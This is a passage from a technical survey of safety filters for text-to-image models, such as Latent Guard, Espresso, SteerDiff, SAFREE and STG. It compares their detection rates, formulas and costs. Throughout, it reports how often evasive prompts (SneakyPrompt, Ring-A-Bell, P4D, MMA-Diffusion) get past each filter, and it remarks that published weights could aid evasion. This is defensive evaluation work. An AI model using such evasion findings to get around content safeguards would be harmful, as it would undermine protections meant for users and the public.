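| Method | Training concepts: explicit | Synonym | Evasive | Held-out concepts: explicit | Synonym | Evasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
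| Word list | 80.5% | 54.9% | 58.7% | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| CLIP similarity | 62.8% | 55.7% | 50.4% | 67.2% | 57.2% | 53.3% |
| Language model | 74.7% | 76.4% | 86.7% | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |
| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% | 82.9% | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

The word list did best on new concepts stated explicitly but dropped to chance when a synonym replaced the listed term. Latent Guard lost only about four points, and was almost as accurate on concepts absent from its training. Comparing the prompt with each concept in CLIP's original space worked poorly, so the gain comes from the trained layer. The language model, which judged prompts without a list, was better on evasive prompts, but it has 7 billion parameters and took 0.383 seconds per prompt. Latent Guard's added layer has 1.3 million parameters and checked 578 concepts in about a millisecond.

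Much of the remaining error may come from the threshold. On explicit wording for the training concepts, Latent Guard had an AUC of 0.985, close to perfect ranking, but its accuracy was only 86.8% because all the tests used the same threshold γ.

CoPro's labels are based on the text of the prompts rather than the images they produce. Q16 or NudeNet flagged Stable Diffusion 1.5's images for only 23.2% of the explicit unsafe test prompts. Some of the other prompts may be harmless in practice, but refusing them still counts as a success in the table.

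### Shortening the list

Liu and colleagues also removed entries from the blacklist at random and measured accuracy again on explicit CoPro prompts and two outside sets. The outside sets were Unsafe Diffusion, an earlier collection of prompts, and a combination of I2P with harmless MS-COCO captions.

| Share of the list in use | Training concepts | Held-out concepts | Unsafe Diffusion | I2P and captions |
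|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.8% | 86.7% | 79.4% | 70.1% |
| 50% | 86.1% | 80.9% | 60.0% | 62.9% |
| 25% | 84.9% | 74.0% | 56.0% | 59.6% |
| 10% | 81.0% | 62.0% | 54.8% | 56.1% |

They took the decline as evidence that detection depends on the list. That holds for the held-out concepts and the outside sets, where detection is already much worse with half the list. But on the training concepts, accuracy was still 81.0% with only a tenth of the entries left. Half of those prompts are safe, so the filter must have stopped at least 62% of the unsafe ones. Most of the prompts it stopped presumably concerned concepts that were no longer listed.

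Deleting a concept from the blacklist may therefore not be enough to allow it, at least if the network was trained on that concept. This is probably because the layer has learned a general notion of harmful text. When the researchers plotted its vectors, safe and unsafe prompts fell into separate regions, although the layer was trained only to match prompts with concepts. An operator who wants to allow something labeled harmful in CoPro might have to retrain the layer on different data.

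### Results on other prompts

On I2P, Latent Guard reduced the share of flagged images from 36.5% to 6.6%, while ESD, the fine-tuning method, reduced it to 31.2%. Refused prompts counted as blank and therefore safe images, so this figure doesn't measure how many harmless requests the filter would refuse.

Latent Guard did much worse in an outside test. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) ran it at its default threshold on 2,216 harmful prompts from T2I-RiskyPrompt and 2,400 harmless ones based on MS-COCO captions. It caught 37.27% of the harmful prompts and flagged 3.79% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation service caught even fewer harmful prompts (30.01%) but flagged only 0.21% of the harmless ones. The harmful set includes logos, cartoon characters and political figures, which a list of violent, sexual and hateful terms may not cover, so part of the shortfall may be due to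 the list rather than the matching. The SteerDiff paper, whose method edits the prompt's embedding, also reports much lower scores for Latent Guard than the original paper did.

The result also changed with the user's dialect. Kim and colleagues had a language model rewrite the prompts in five varieties of English and checked that the meaning stayed the same. In African American Vernacular English, Latent Guard flagged 15.12 percentage points more of the harmful prompts and 4.29 points more of the harmless ones, which more than doubled its false-alarm rate. In Indian English, it flagged 2.71 points fewer of the harmful prompts. A filter that compares meanings should give nearly the same answer for every dialect, so the learned embedding space evidently still encodes some of the wording.

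Liu and colleagues acknowledged that results depend heavily on the blacklist and that prompts written by a language model may differ from real ones. They also warned that attackers could use the published weights to design prompts that evade Latent Guard, and advised services to train their own version on fresh data. The evasive prompts in their tests targeted only the text encoder. The layer must be retrained for each encoder, and with the one from Stable Diffusion 2.1, accuracy on evasive prompts for the training concepts fell from 82.9% to 70.2%.

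### Espresso: checking the finished image

A prompt filter cannot reliably catch innocuous words that happen to produce an offensive picture. Espresso, from Das, Duddu and colleagues (2024), in *Espresso*, waits for the picture and compares its CLIP vector x with the text vectors of two concepts, an unacceptable one, u, and an acceptable one, a:

P = exp(cos(x, u) / τ) / [exp(cos(x, u) / τ) + exp(cos(x, a) / τ)]

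If the image matches the unacceptable concept better, Espresso gives the user a replacement image. The constant τ is 0.01, so small differences in cosine similarity change P substantially. With cosines of 0.26 for "violence" and 0.24 for "peaceful", P is 0.88 and Espresso replaces the image. Stable Diffusion's safety checker appears to use only the similarity to unacceptable concepts. If so, an evasive prompt can lower that similarity by moving the image in any direction away from those concepts, whereas Espresso also requires the image to move closer to the acceptable concept. Das and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP to push the two concepts farther apart.

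The acceptable concept is either the opposite of the unacceptable one or a broader category, such as "robot" for R2D2. For nudity, the team chose "clean" over "clothed" because "clothed" led the filter to block acceptable pictures with a little bare skin.

On I2P, Espresso missed 14% of unacceptable images for nudity and 20% for violence, compared with 39% and 90% for a classifier published with the Unsafe Diffusion prompts. Espresso missed 53% in the "disturbing" category, which covers many different kinds of content. On harmless captions, it blocked 1% of images for nudity and 8% for violence, while the classifier blocked 1% for each. Evasive nudity prompts got past Espresso 6% of the time when generated with an adapted version of Ring-A-Bell and 40% with SneakyPrompt, which targets filters, compared with 95% and 67% for the classifier.

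The wording of the excluded concept had a large effect. When it was "Nemo", the match between delivered pictures and harmless captions fell to 0.37 of the normal level. Das and colleagues blamed ambiguity, since Nemo is both a cartoon fish and Jules Verne's submarine captain. Changing the wording to "Nemo fish" raised the match to 0.97 on a smaller validation set, and the filter remained effective. The tests covered one concept at a time, so they don't show how errors would add up over a list as long as Latent Guard's.

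### What blocking gains and loses

Blocking doesn't change the images generated from prompts that pass, whereas SLD worsened FID at every setting. Unlike an image filter such as Espresso, a prompt filter also avoids the computation of generating images for blocked prompts. Blocking can also work where steering is weak. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the keyword list cut the success rate of requests for copyrighted cartoon characters from 82.6% to 3.0%, while the steering methods gave inadequate protection. However, those prompts were plainly worded, and names are easy for a keyword list to match.

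Filtering mainly harms people whose requests are legitimate. When a filter wrongly flags a prompt, the user gets no picture, whereas a false alarm from a steering method may alter a detail or spoil the picture. Even a correct detection can be unhelpful, because the flagged concept may be one removable element in an otherwise acceptable scene. Steering may also treat speakers of different dialects more evenly. Kim and colleagues found SLD relatively robust to dialect because it acts during image generation and the generator was largely insensitive to dialect.

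Services can combine Latent Guard with Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD). Liu and colleagues recommended checking prompts against a word list, then using Latent Guard to catch rephrasing, SLD during generation, and a classifier on the finished image. In that sequence, borderline prompts that either text filter refuses never reach SLD.

*InGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, uses a classifier on the text encoder's output to sort prompts into unsafe, risky and benign. It refuses the unsafe ones, edits the embeddings of the risky ones to obtain a safe picture, and passes the benign ones unchanged. A second check partway through sampling stops pictures that still look unsafe, which saves at least half of the sampling steps for those requests. On the team's own set of 10,000 prompts, 97.9% to 98.8% of outcomes were safe across five recent models. This matched or exceeded the safety of a conventional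 pair of prompt and image filters, with 57.5% to 73.5% less disturbance to benign requests.

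## SteerDiff, SAFREE and Safe Text Embedding Guidance: changing the prompt's embedding

Latent Guard can detect that a prompt involves murder, but it can then only refuse the prompt. Other safeguards change the prompt's embedding so that the image model draws a safer version of the request. SteerDiff learns the change from pairs of phrases, and SAFREE calculates it from a written list. Safe Text Embedding Guidance scores the picture as it forms and adjusts the embedding to improve the score.

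### A learned map from "killed" to "saved"

SteerDiff, by Zhang and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, has two trained parts. The first is a small neural network that classifies the embedding of a phrase as safe or unsafe. It moves over the prompt in a sliding window and tests single words and short runs of words, because some phrases, such as "screw you", are offensive only as a whole.

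The second part is a matrix W that moves the embedding of an unsafe phrase towards a safe one:

E_steered = η · W · E_unsafe + (1 − η) · E_unsafe

The strength η sets how far the embedding moves. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and W turned the embedding of "killed" from (1.0, 0.2) into (0.2, 0.8). At η = 0.5, the result would be (0.6, 0.5), halfway between the two.

Training looks for the W that minimizes

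‖E_safe − W · E_unsafe‖²

over 2,378 pairs of phrases. One pair is "killed" and "saved", which should turn "A man got killed" into something like "A man got saved". The unsafe phrases include 578 terms from CoPro, Latent Guard's dataset, and others that a language model generated. The language model also chose the substitute concepts. Its instructions were to return the opposite of each phrase or, if there was none, a more general and harmless word. The classifier learned from the same 2,378 unsafe phrases and 19,012 safe ones.

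### SteerDiff's results on I2P

Zhang and colleagues generated three images per I2P prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted an image as inappropriate if Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. For comparison, they made a word blacklist from the unsafe phrases in SteerDiff's training data.

| Category | No safeguard | Word blacklist | SLD, maximum | SteerDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 27.27% | 19.48% | 3.90% | 5.63% |
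| Harassment | 19.05% | 14.68% | 3.76% | 4.25% |
| Violence | 27.65% | 17.99% | 5.29% | 2.91% |
| Self-harm | 30.34% | 18.23% | 2.25% | 4.74% |
| Sexual content | 46.29% | 21.59% | 8.38% | 6.89% or 16.33% |
| Shocking images | 35.98% | 22.31% | 6.31% | 6.78% |
| Illegal activity | 18.16% | 10.87% | 2.75% | 3.99% |
| Overall | 30.17% | 17.86% | 5.15% | 4.51% |

SteerDiff has the lowest overall rate, but its lead over SLD is doubtful. The paper's 2024 version reported 2.36% for SteerDiff on sexual content. The current version, from October 2025, reports 6.89% in one table and 16.33% in another, but the overall rate is still 4.51%. Even with the lower of those two scores, a plain average of the seven categories is 5.0% for SteerDiff and 4.7% for SLD. SLD also did better in at least five of the categories.

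The current version reports an overall reduction of over 95%, but a fall from 30.17% to 4.51% is a reduction of 85%, as the 2024 version stated.

SteerDiff's advantage over the word blacklist is much larger. Since both safeguards started from the same unsafe phrases, SteerDiff must be catching prompts that don't contain the exact words. The I2P scores don't measure how many harmless requests it alters.

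On harmless MS-COCO captions, the 2024 version reports an FID of 15.45 with SteerDiff and 16.47 without it, while the CLIP score fell from 0.81 to 0.78. These results suggest little damage, but the captions were an easy test because the classifier's safe training examples included 500 captions from the same set. The FID comparison with SLD is also unreliable, because Zhang and colleagues copied SLD's scores from the original SLD paper, where the unprotected model had an FID of 14.43 rather than 16.47.

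The 2024 version also tested evasive prompts. P4D prompts for nudity succeeded 25.36% of the time against SteerDiff, 37.25% against SLD's maximum setting and 55.40% against ESD, the fine-tuning method. When the P4D prompts covered all seven categories, SteerDiff's lead over SLD shrank to less than two percentage points (29.16% compared with 30.95%). With SneakyPrompt, the rates were 7.5% for SteerDiff and 8.5% for SLD.

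### The comparison with Latent Guard

Zhang and colleagues also compared SteerDiff with Latent Guard as a detector of unsafe prompts. They counted every I2P prompt as unsafe and measured recall, the share of unsafe prompts that a detector finds. SteerDiff had a recall of 99.77% and Latent Guard 30.13%.

That standard is questionable because many I2P prompts are probably harmless. Without a safeguard, only about 30% of the images from these prompts were flagged, though the share of prompts that can yield a flagged image is higher, since each prompt produced three images. A detector that flagged every prompt would have a recall of 100%. SteerDiff's score therefore shows that it alters almost every prompt in the set, including many that may not need it. Latent Guard's low score may reflect both dangerous prompts that it missed and harmless ones that it rightly passed.

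The sliding window may contribute to this. If one unsafe window is enough to trigger steering, long prompts have more chances of a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of harmless windows and its errors were independent, a harmless prompt with 5 windows would trigger a false alarm about 10% of the time, and one with 50 windows about 64% of the time.

A false alarm inconveniences the user less with steering than with refusal, so the two systems can reasonably use different thresholds. A difference in recall is therefore weak evidence of which is the better detector. A fairer test would label each prompt by the images it produces and also report false alarms.

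### SteerDiff's limits

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that one matrix has to handle every kind of harm. The best replacement for a violent act may be its opposite, but a slur or a body part may not have an opposite. Since W is linear and learned from all the pairs together, it can only approximate these different changes. The strength η is also fixed, so it is the same for a mildly suggestive phrase as for an explicit one.

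The categories also depend on culture. Zhang and colleagues warn that SteerDiff may mainly reflect the values of the groups most prominent in its training data, and that developers would need to update its data and trained parts as norms change. This weakens the paper's claim that an operator can define the blacklist while the system is in use, because adding a phrase to the list doesn't train the classifier to recognize it or W to replace it.

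### SAFREE: moving tokens out of a subspace

Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, avoided training by calculating the change directly from a list of phrases. For nudity, the list includes "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography". The text encoder turns each phrase into one vector, and these vectors become the columns of a matrix C. All the weighted sums of the columns make up the concept subspace, which is a line if the list has one phrase and a plane if it has two phrases that point in different directions. The matrix

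P_C = C (CᵀC)⁻¹ Cᵀ

projects a vector onto the nearest point in that subspace. With I for the identity matrix, (I − P_C) · p is the part of p that lies outside it.

SAFREE first has to find the tokens that bring the prompt close to the listed concepts. It leaves out one token at a time, averages the embeddings of the others, and measures how far this average p̄_i is from the subspace:

d_i = ‖(I − P_C) · p̄_i‖

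If leaving out a token takes the prompt farther from the subspace, that token was pulling the prompt towards it. SAFREE flags a token when its d_i is more than 1% above the mean of the other distances. It then replaces the token's vector p with

p_new = P_I · (I − P_C) · p

where P_I projects onto the space spanned by the averages p̄_i. This second projection is meant to keep the new vector close to the rest of the user's prompt.

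For example, suppose the only listed concept is "blood", with vector (1, 0). The prompt's three tokens are "portrait" at (0.1, 1.0), "bloody" at (0.9, 0.2) and "man" at (0.2, 0.9). Each token's distance from the subspace is then the absolute value of its second coordinate.

| Token left out | Average of the others | Distance d_i | Mean of the other distances | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "portrait" | (0.55, 0.55) | 0.55 | 0.775 | No |
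| "bloody" | (0.15, 0.95) | 0.95 | 0.575 | Yes |
| "man" | (0.50, 0.60) | 0.60 | 0.75 | No |

Only "bloody" is flagged, and setting its first number to zero changes it from (0.9, 0.2) to (0, 0.2). The averages in this example span the whole plane, so P_I changes nothing. In a real embedding with hundreds of dimensions, P_I can put back a little of what the first projection removed.

SAFREE flags tokens by comparing them with the average for the prompt. A harmless prompt can easily contain a token that is 1% above that average, so SAFREE may alter it too. If an evasive prompt spreads its unsafe meaning evenly, there may be no single token that stands out enough to be flagged.

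The length of the list also matters, because each phrase that points in a new direction removes one more dimension from every flagged token. A later comparison used a 17-entry list for nudity that included "Sexual Orientation", an entry that could alter harmless prompts about gay couples.

SAFREE also limits how long the edited embedding is in use. The number of sampling steps is

10 · sigmoid(1 − cos(p, p_proj))

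rounded to a whole number, where p_proj is the projected prompt and sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The more the projection changes the prompt, the longer the edit lasts. The range is narrow, however. The formula gives 5 steps when the two embeddings point the same way, 7 when they are at right angles, and 9 when they are opposite. After that, the sampler returns to the user's original embedding. A final component works on the image network's features, where it weakens broad structures and colours that the edited prompt has made stronger than the original did.

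### SAFREE's results

Yoon and colleagues tested how well different methods prevent nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their comparison included RECE, which edits the attention weights by formula, and MACE, which fine-tunes the model. The first five columns below give the share of prompts that produced nudity. FID compares pictures from harmless captions with the unprotected model's output.

| Safeguard | I2P | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiff | FID |
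|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 98.7% | 83.1% | 95.7% | 69.7% | – |
| SLD, maximum | 11.5% | 74.2% | 57.0% | 83.7% | 47.9% | 50.51 |
| RECE | 6.4% | 38.1% | 13.4% | 67.5% | 65.5% | 37.60 |
| MACE | 2.3% | 14.6% | 7.6% | 18.3% | 17.6% | 52.24 |
| SAFREE | 3.4% | 38.4% | 11.4% | 58.5% | 28.2% | 36.35 |

SAFREE did much better than SLD on all five sets and changed harmless pictures less. MACE was safer than SAFREE, but it changed harmless pictures more and lowered their CLIP score from 31.3 to 29.4, while SAFREE lowered it to 31.1. More than half of the MMA-Diffusion prompts succeeded against SAFREE. Yoon and colleagues also acknowledge that SAFREE can fail when a prompt only implies the unsafe content.

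Much of the protection seems to come from finding the right tokens, and less from the projection. Simply replacing the flagged tokens with empty ones gave an attack success rate of 43.0% on P4D and 51.2% on MMA-Diffusion. The full method did better on P4D (38.4%) but worse on MMA-Diffusion (58.5%). Its FID was slightly better, at 36.4 compared with 37.6.

Yoon and colleagues tested SAFREE on artists' styles by asking GPT-4o to pick the artist from five names. When they used SAFREE to exclude Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o recognized it in 35% of the pictures, down from 95%, while recognition of four other famous artists fell from 95% to 85%. With SLD's medium setting, recognition of Van Gogh's style stayed at 95%.

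SAFREE was less precise than these figures suggest. When it was used to exclude Kelly McKernan's style, it changed the pictures for prompts naming other artists almost as much as those for prompts naming McKernan. The LPIPS distances from the unprotected model's pictures were 0.39 and 0.40, respectively. GPT-4o could still usually identify the other artists.

SAFREE took 9.85 seconds to generate an image with 100 sampling steps on an A6000 graphics card. SLD took 9.82 seconds, and a model edited with UCE took 6.78. SAFREE needs no preparation, whereas fine-tuning with ESD took about 75 minutes.

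### SAFREE on newer models

SAFREE works with more than one architecture. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, it cut the success rate of MMA-Diffusion prompts from 50.1% to 16.9% on SDXL and from 52.8% to 16.5% on Stable Diffusion 3. It was less effective against Ring-A-Bell prompts on Stable Diffusion 3, where the rate fell from 64.6% to 43.0%. It also works on video generators, though less well. With CogVideoX, it lowered the share of unsafe videos from 80.1% to 59.0% for violence and from 75.8% to 30.3% for sexual content.

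*InGuard* retested SAFREE in 2026 on five recent models, as a baseline for SAGE, the component of its system that edits embeddings. Both methods received the same prompts, which a classifier had marked as risky. The table shows how often each method made an unsafe picture safe, and how often it noticeably altered a picture that was already harmless.

| Model | Made safe: SAFREE | Made safe: SAGE | Harmless but altered: SAFREE | Harmless but altered: SAGE |
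|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 49.2% | 67.0% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 46.7% | 55.9% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 21.4% | 29.9% | 8.6% | 7.5% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 58.2% | 67.6% | 10.0% | 4.9% |
| InternVL-U | 29.2% | 54.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% |

SAFREE left at least 40% of the unsafe pictures unsafe on every model, and nearly 80% on HunyuanImage. SAGE did better on every model but also failed often, which is why InGuard adds a check during sampling. A picture counted as a success if it was safe, even if it didn't show what the user had asked for.

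SAGE keeps SAFREE's basic calculation but makes several changes. It replaces the yes-or-no threshold with a gradual one:

p_new = (1 − w) · p + w · p̂

where p̂ is the fully projected vector and the weight w rises from 0 to 1 as the token's score increases. Suppose the threshold is 1.01 times the average distance. SAFREE would leave a token at 1.00 unchanged and fully project one at 1.02. With a gradual rule, their weights might be 0.45 and 0.55, so a small error in the score matters less.

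SAGE also uses a classifier to match its concepts to the risk, selecting 13 phrases for pornography, 11 for gore, or the English and Chinese names of one protected character. A request for a cartoon character therefore keeps directions related to blood unless the classifier also detects gore. SAGE reverses the order of the two projections so that the final vector has no component along the listed concepts, and it uses the edited embedding at every sampling step. The team tested these changes only together, with thresholds set separately for each model and risk, so it is unclear which helped most.

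### Safe Text Embedding Guidance: scoring the picture as it forms

SteerDiff and SAFREE use only the text to determine how to change the embedding, so they can miss a prompt whose words look harmless. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Na, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduces STG, which estimates the final image partway through sampling, scores its safety, and changes the embedding to raise the score.

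Instead of subtracting only part of the predicted noise from the current latent z_t, STG subtracts all of it at once, which gives a rough version of the finished latent:

ẑ₀ = [z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε(c)] / √ᾱ_t

Here ᾱ_t is a known number between 0 and 1 that rises as the noise decreases. If one number in the latent is 1.0, the predicted noise is 0.5 and ᾱ_t is 0.64, the estimate is (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.875. STG then updates the embedding c:

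c ← c + ρ · ∇_c g(ẑ₀)

The function g is the safety score of the estimated image, ρ is the strength, and the gradient ∇_c g shows how a small change in each number of the embedding would affect the score. For example, if raising one number lowers the score, STG reduces that number.

The operator excludes a concept by choosing g. For nudity, g is the negative sum of NudeNet's confidence scores for exposed body parts, so two detections at 0.7 and 0.5 give −1.2. For violence, g is the negative CLIP score between the image and the words "bleeding, suffering, with a gun, horror". For an artist's style, g is the image's CLIP score with "art" minus its score with the artist's name, which makes general art the substitute concept. STG updates the embedding only when the image seems unsafe enough, and only in the middle of sampling, such as steps 5 to 45 of 50.

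Na and colleagues also tested SDG, which uses the same score to change the latent directly, and found that it did more damage to harmless pictures. FID on MS-COCO captions was 23.22 without a safeguard, 22.00 with STG and 26.90 with SDG. Their mathematical explanation starts from the fact that a detector's score may rank images correctly without being an accurate probability that they are safe. SDG moves the latent in whatever direction improves the score, while STG can affect the picture only through the text embedding, so its result also depends on which images the model is likely to generate from that embedding. In a two-dimensional simulation where the right answer was known, distorting the score affected STG less than SDG.

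STG matched captions slightly less well than the unprotected model, with a CLIP score of 31.14 compared with 31.96. SAFREE did worse on both measures, with an FID of 28.39 and a CLIP score of 30.27.

### What STG gains and costs

Na and colleagues measured time and memory use on Stable Diffusion 1.4, as well as results on Ring-A-Bell prompts for nudity. In the table, LPIPS compares each method's pictures with the unprotected model's, and times are for four images.

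| Safeguard | Time | Graphics memory | Success rate | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 s | 8.2 GB | 92% | – |
| SLD | 22.7 s | 13.5 GB | 24% | 0.35 |
| SAFREE | 23.2 s | 13.6 GB | 64% | 0.27 |
| STG, fast setting | 23.9 s | 45.4 GB | 21% | 0.10 |
| STG, medium setting | 30.4 s | 45.4 GB | 12% | 0.16 |
| STG, slow setting | 50.8 s | 45.4 GB | 8% | 0.16 |
| STG, medium, half precision | 20.7 s | 22.8 GB | 8% | 0.16 |

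At its fast setting, STG was about as quick and safe as SLD, and its pictures stayed much closer to the originals. But it needed more than three times the memory, because calculating the gradient means working backwards through the image network. Storing numbers at half precision halved the memory without weakening the safeguard. It also made STG faster than full-precision SLD, though half precision might speed up SLD too.

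SAFREE's success rate of 64% is far above the 11.4% that Yoon and colleagues reported for Ring-A-Bell. Na and colleagues attribute the difference to their use of the official prompt set from Ring-A-Bell's developers, which they describe as harder than the version in the SAFREE paper.

Na and colleagues used NudeNet both to steer the images and to score them for nudity, so STG's images might have passed this detector while still containing some nudity. They therefore scored the images again with a different classifier. Some scores changed, but STG still gave better protection than the other methods for a similar amount of change to the picture. For violence, they steered with CLIP and used GPT-4o to rate the images. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with Q16's.

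STG was also more precise than SAFREE with artists' styles. When the team excluded McKernan's style, GPT-4o recognized it in 10% of the pictures with STG and 25% with SAFREE, down from 90%. The LPIPS distance for the other artists' pictures was 0.10 with STG and 0.46 with SAFREE. But GPT-4o recognized those artists slightly less often with STG (65%) than with SAFREE (71%).

STG works on newer models if the operator accepts larger changes to the image. At the strictest setting tested, the success rate of Ring-A-Bell prompts for violence fell from 89% to 30% on FLUX, from 88% to 32% on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 96% to 23% on SDXL. On a fast model that samples in only four steps, it fell from 98% to 20%. Looser settings preserved more of the original image but blocked less violence. On FLUX, 72% of the prompts still succeeded at the loosest setting. Na and colleagues did not run other safeguards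 on these models, so the results don't show whether STG still outperforms them there.

The method depends on having a good safety score. NudeNet was built to detect nudity and picks up visual details that a text-based safeguard would miss, but many concepts have no such detector. CLIP can score almost any description, though the operator has to find words that cover the whole concept. The strength, ρ, also needs tuning for each task. Na and colleagues used values between 0.5 and 1.8 for nudity, 5 for Van Gogh's style and 15 for McKernan's.

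## Embeddings learned from images: as negative prompts and with a built-in blacklist

An operator who cannot find words that cover an excluded concept may still have pictures of it. An optimizer can use those pictures to search for an embedding that makes the model draw the concept, and a safeguard can then steer away from that embedding. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced this search method, called textual inversion, for the opposite purpose of letting users request pictures of things that no existing word describes precisely enough, such as their own cat or a favourite toy.

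### Finding a word for a set of pictures

The text encoder first uses a table to convert each token into a vector, which has 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Textual inversion adds a row to the table for an invented word, here called S, and optimizes the numbers in that row. The rest of the text encoder and the image network stay frozen.

Each training step pairs a noisy latent of one of the pictures with a neutral caption such as "A photo of S". The optimizer then adjusts the new vector v to reduce the model's original training loss:

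L(v) = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(v))‖²

Here c(v) is the text embedding of the caption when S has the vector v, and E is the average over pictures, captions, noise and noise levels. The original training adjusted the weights θ to reduce the error, while this training adjusts only v. Afterwards S works like any other word, so a user can ask for "an oil painting of S".

Gal and colleagues learned each concept from three to five pictures in 5,000 steps, which took about two hours on two graphics cards. They started each search from the vector of a broad word such as "cat". A single vector reproduced the subject about as well as two or three, and combined better with other words. Captions of up to 30 words, written by people who had seen the pictures, captured the subject less well.

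They also varied the number of pictures of one headless sculpture from 1 to 25 and found that about five worked best. With more pictures, the vector moved farther from the vectors of real words and became harder to combine with those words, while the likeness barely improved. This result comes from one object, whereas an excluded concept such as violence covers far more varied scenes.

### Why a written list may fail on a fine-tuned model

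Fine-tuning and inference-time steering act on different parts of the system, but Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that combining them often helps little and sometimes makes results worse. They attribute this to the fine-tuned model no longer responding to the words on the safeguard's list.

SLD, for instance, subtracts a multiple of the difference between the predictions for the blacklist and for the empty prompt. Suppose that for one number in the latent, a fine-tuned network predicts 0.40 with the empty prompt and 0.41 with the word "nudity". SLD then subtracts a multiple of only 0.01. If another embedding still makes the network draw nudity and yields a prediction of 0.70, the difference for that embedding is 0.30.

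Earlier work had shown that textual inversion can find embeddings that recover a concept fine-tuning was supposed to erase. Shin and colleagues use this weakness for defence. They run textual inversion on the fine-tuned model with pictures of the excluded concept, then give SLD or SAFREE the learned embedding in place of the written list. Neither safeguard needs any other change.

### The fine-tuned model and the test

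The fine-tuned model is a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 treated with DUO, a method that Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*. DUO learns from pairs of pictures. To make a pair, the team generated an unsafe picture, added some noise to it and removed the noise again with negative guidance against the excluded concept. The second picture keeps the person and the background but not, for example, the nudity. Fine-tuning then makes the model favour the safe picture of each pair. Its objective has the form

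E[r(x)] − β · KL(tuned ‖ original)

where r(x) is a reward that is higher for safe pictures and KL measures how far the tuned model has drifted from the original. A small β permits more drift, so it means stronger fine-tuning. Park and colleagues found violence too varied to remove in one piece. They tuned separately for blood, suffering, guns and horror, and merged the results.

Shin and colleagues made four versions of the model, with β at 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000. To collect images of nudity, they ran I2P's sexual prompts through the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and kept the 77 pictures in which NudeNet found nudity with a score of at least 0.75. For violence, they generated 150 pictures from I2P prompts that Q16 rates as highly inappropriate. They learned one embedding per concept for each model, which took 3,000 steps and about 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

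The nudity test used 95 evasive prompts from Ring-A-Bell, and the violence test used 150 other I2P prompts. Defence success is the share of pictures that the detector (NudeNet for nudity, Q16 for violence) classifies as safe. Prior preservation is 1 minus the LPIPS distance from the original model's pictures, so a higher value means less change. SLD ran at its medium setting. Each cell below gives defence success, then prior preservation.

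| Nudity | DUO alone | SLD, written list | SLD, learned | SAFREE, written list | SAFREE, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 250 | 89.7%, 0.537 | 94.7%, 0.541 | 100%, 0.418 | 93.7%, 0.549 | 98.9%, 0.485 |
| β = 500 | 92.6%, 0.696 | 93.7%, 0.677 | 97.9%, 0.560 | 84.2%, 0.652 | 96.8%, 0.557 |
| β = 1,000 | 71.6%, 0.771 | 71.6%, 0.744 | 98.9%, 0.630 | 68.4%, 0.666 | 95.8%, 0.591 |
| β = 2,000 | 44.2%, 0.802 | 48.4%, 0.777 | 93.7%, 0.712 | 56.8%, 0.678 | 94.7%, 0.632 |

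| Violence | DUO alone | SLD, written list | SLD, learned | SAFREE, written list | SAFREE, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 250 | 60.7%, 0.316 | 56.0%, 0.310 | 62.0%, 0.223 | 54.0%, 0.312 | 74.0%, 0.184 |
| β = 500 | 75.3%, 0.632 | 77.3%, 0.639 | 81.3%, 0.422 | 78.7%, 0.599 | 93.3%, 0.407 |
| β = 1,000 | 61.3%, 0.820 | 76.0%, 0.784 | 88.0%, 0.693 | 79.3%, 0.733 | 94.7%, 0.676 |
| β = 2,000 | 18.7%, 0.917 | 58.0%, 0.832 | 76.0%, 0.788 | 57.3%, 0.747 | 83.3%, 0.715 |

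### Comparing results at equal protection

On every model, the learned embedding blocked more than the written list but also changed the pictures more. For nudity at β = 1,000, DUO alone had a defence success of 71.6%, and adding SLD with its written list did not change that. The learned embedding raised it to 98.9%, while preservation fell from 0.744 to 0.630. Because a safeguard can always block more by distorting pictures more, it is fairer to compare settings with the same defence success.

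For nudity, SLD reached 93.7% with both the written list (β = 500) and the learned embedding (β = 2,000), but preservation was higher with the embedding (0.712, compared with 0.677 for the list). For violence, SLD reached 76.0% with both the list (β = 1,000) and the embedding (β = 2,000), and preservation was almost the same (0.784 with the list and 0.788 with the embedding). Shin and colleagues conclude that their method defends better at the same preservation for both concepts. At these levels of protection, the SLD results support this conclusion for nudity but hardly for violence.

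DUO alone at β = 500 did almost as well as SLD with the learned embedding at β = 2,000. It blocked 92.6% of the nudity prompts, one prompt fewer, and changed the pictures only slightly more, with a preservation of 0.696. An operator satisfied with blocking about 93% could therefore choose a suitable β and skip the extra guidance. The learned embedding is more useful for stricter protection. No combination with a written list blocked more than 94.7% of the nudity prompts or 79.3% of the violence prompts, whereas the learned embedding reached 98.9% and 94.7% with preservation still above 0.6.

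The preservation score is hard to interpret because the paper does not specify which prompts produced the pictures. If they were the harmful test prompts, a successful safeguard must lower the score by removing the nudity or violence in the original pictures. Scores on harmless captions would show more clearly what ordinary users lose.

### Is fine-tuning really the cause?

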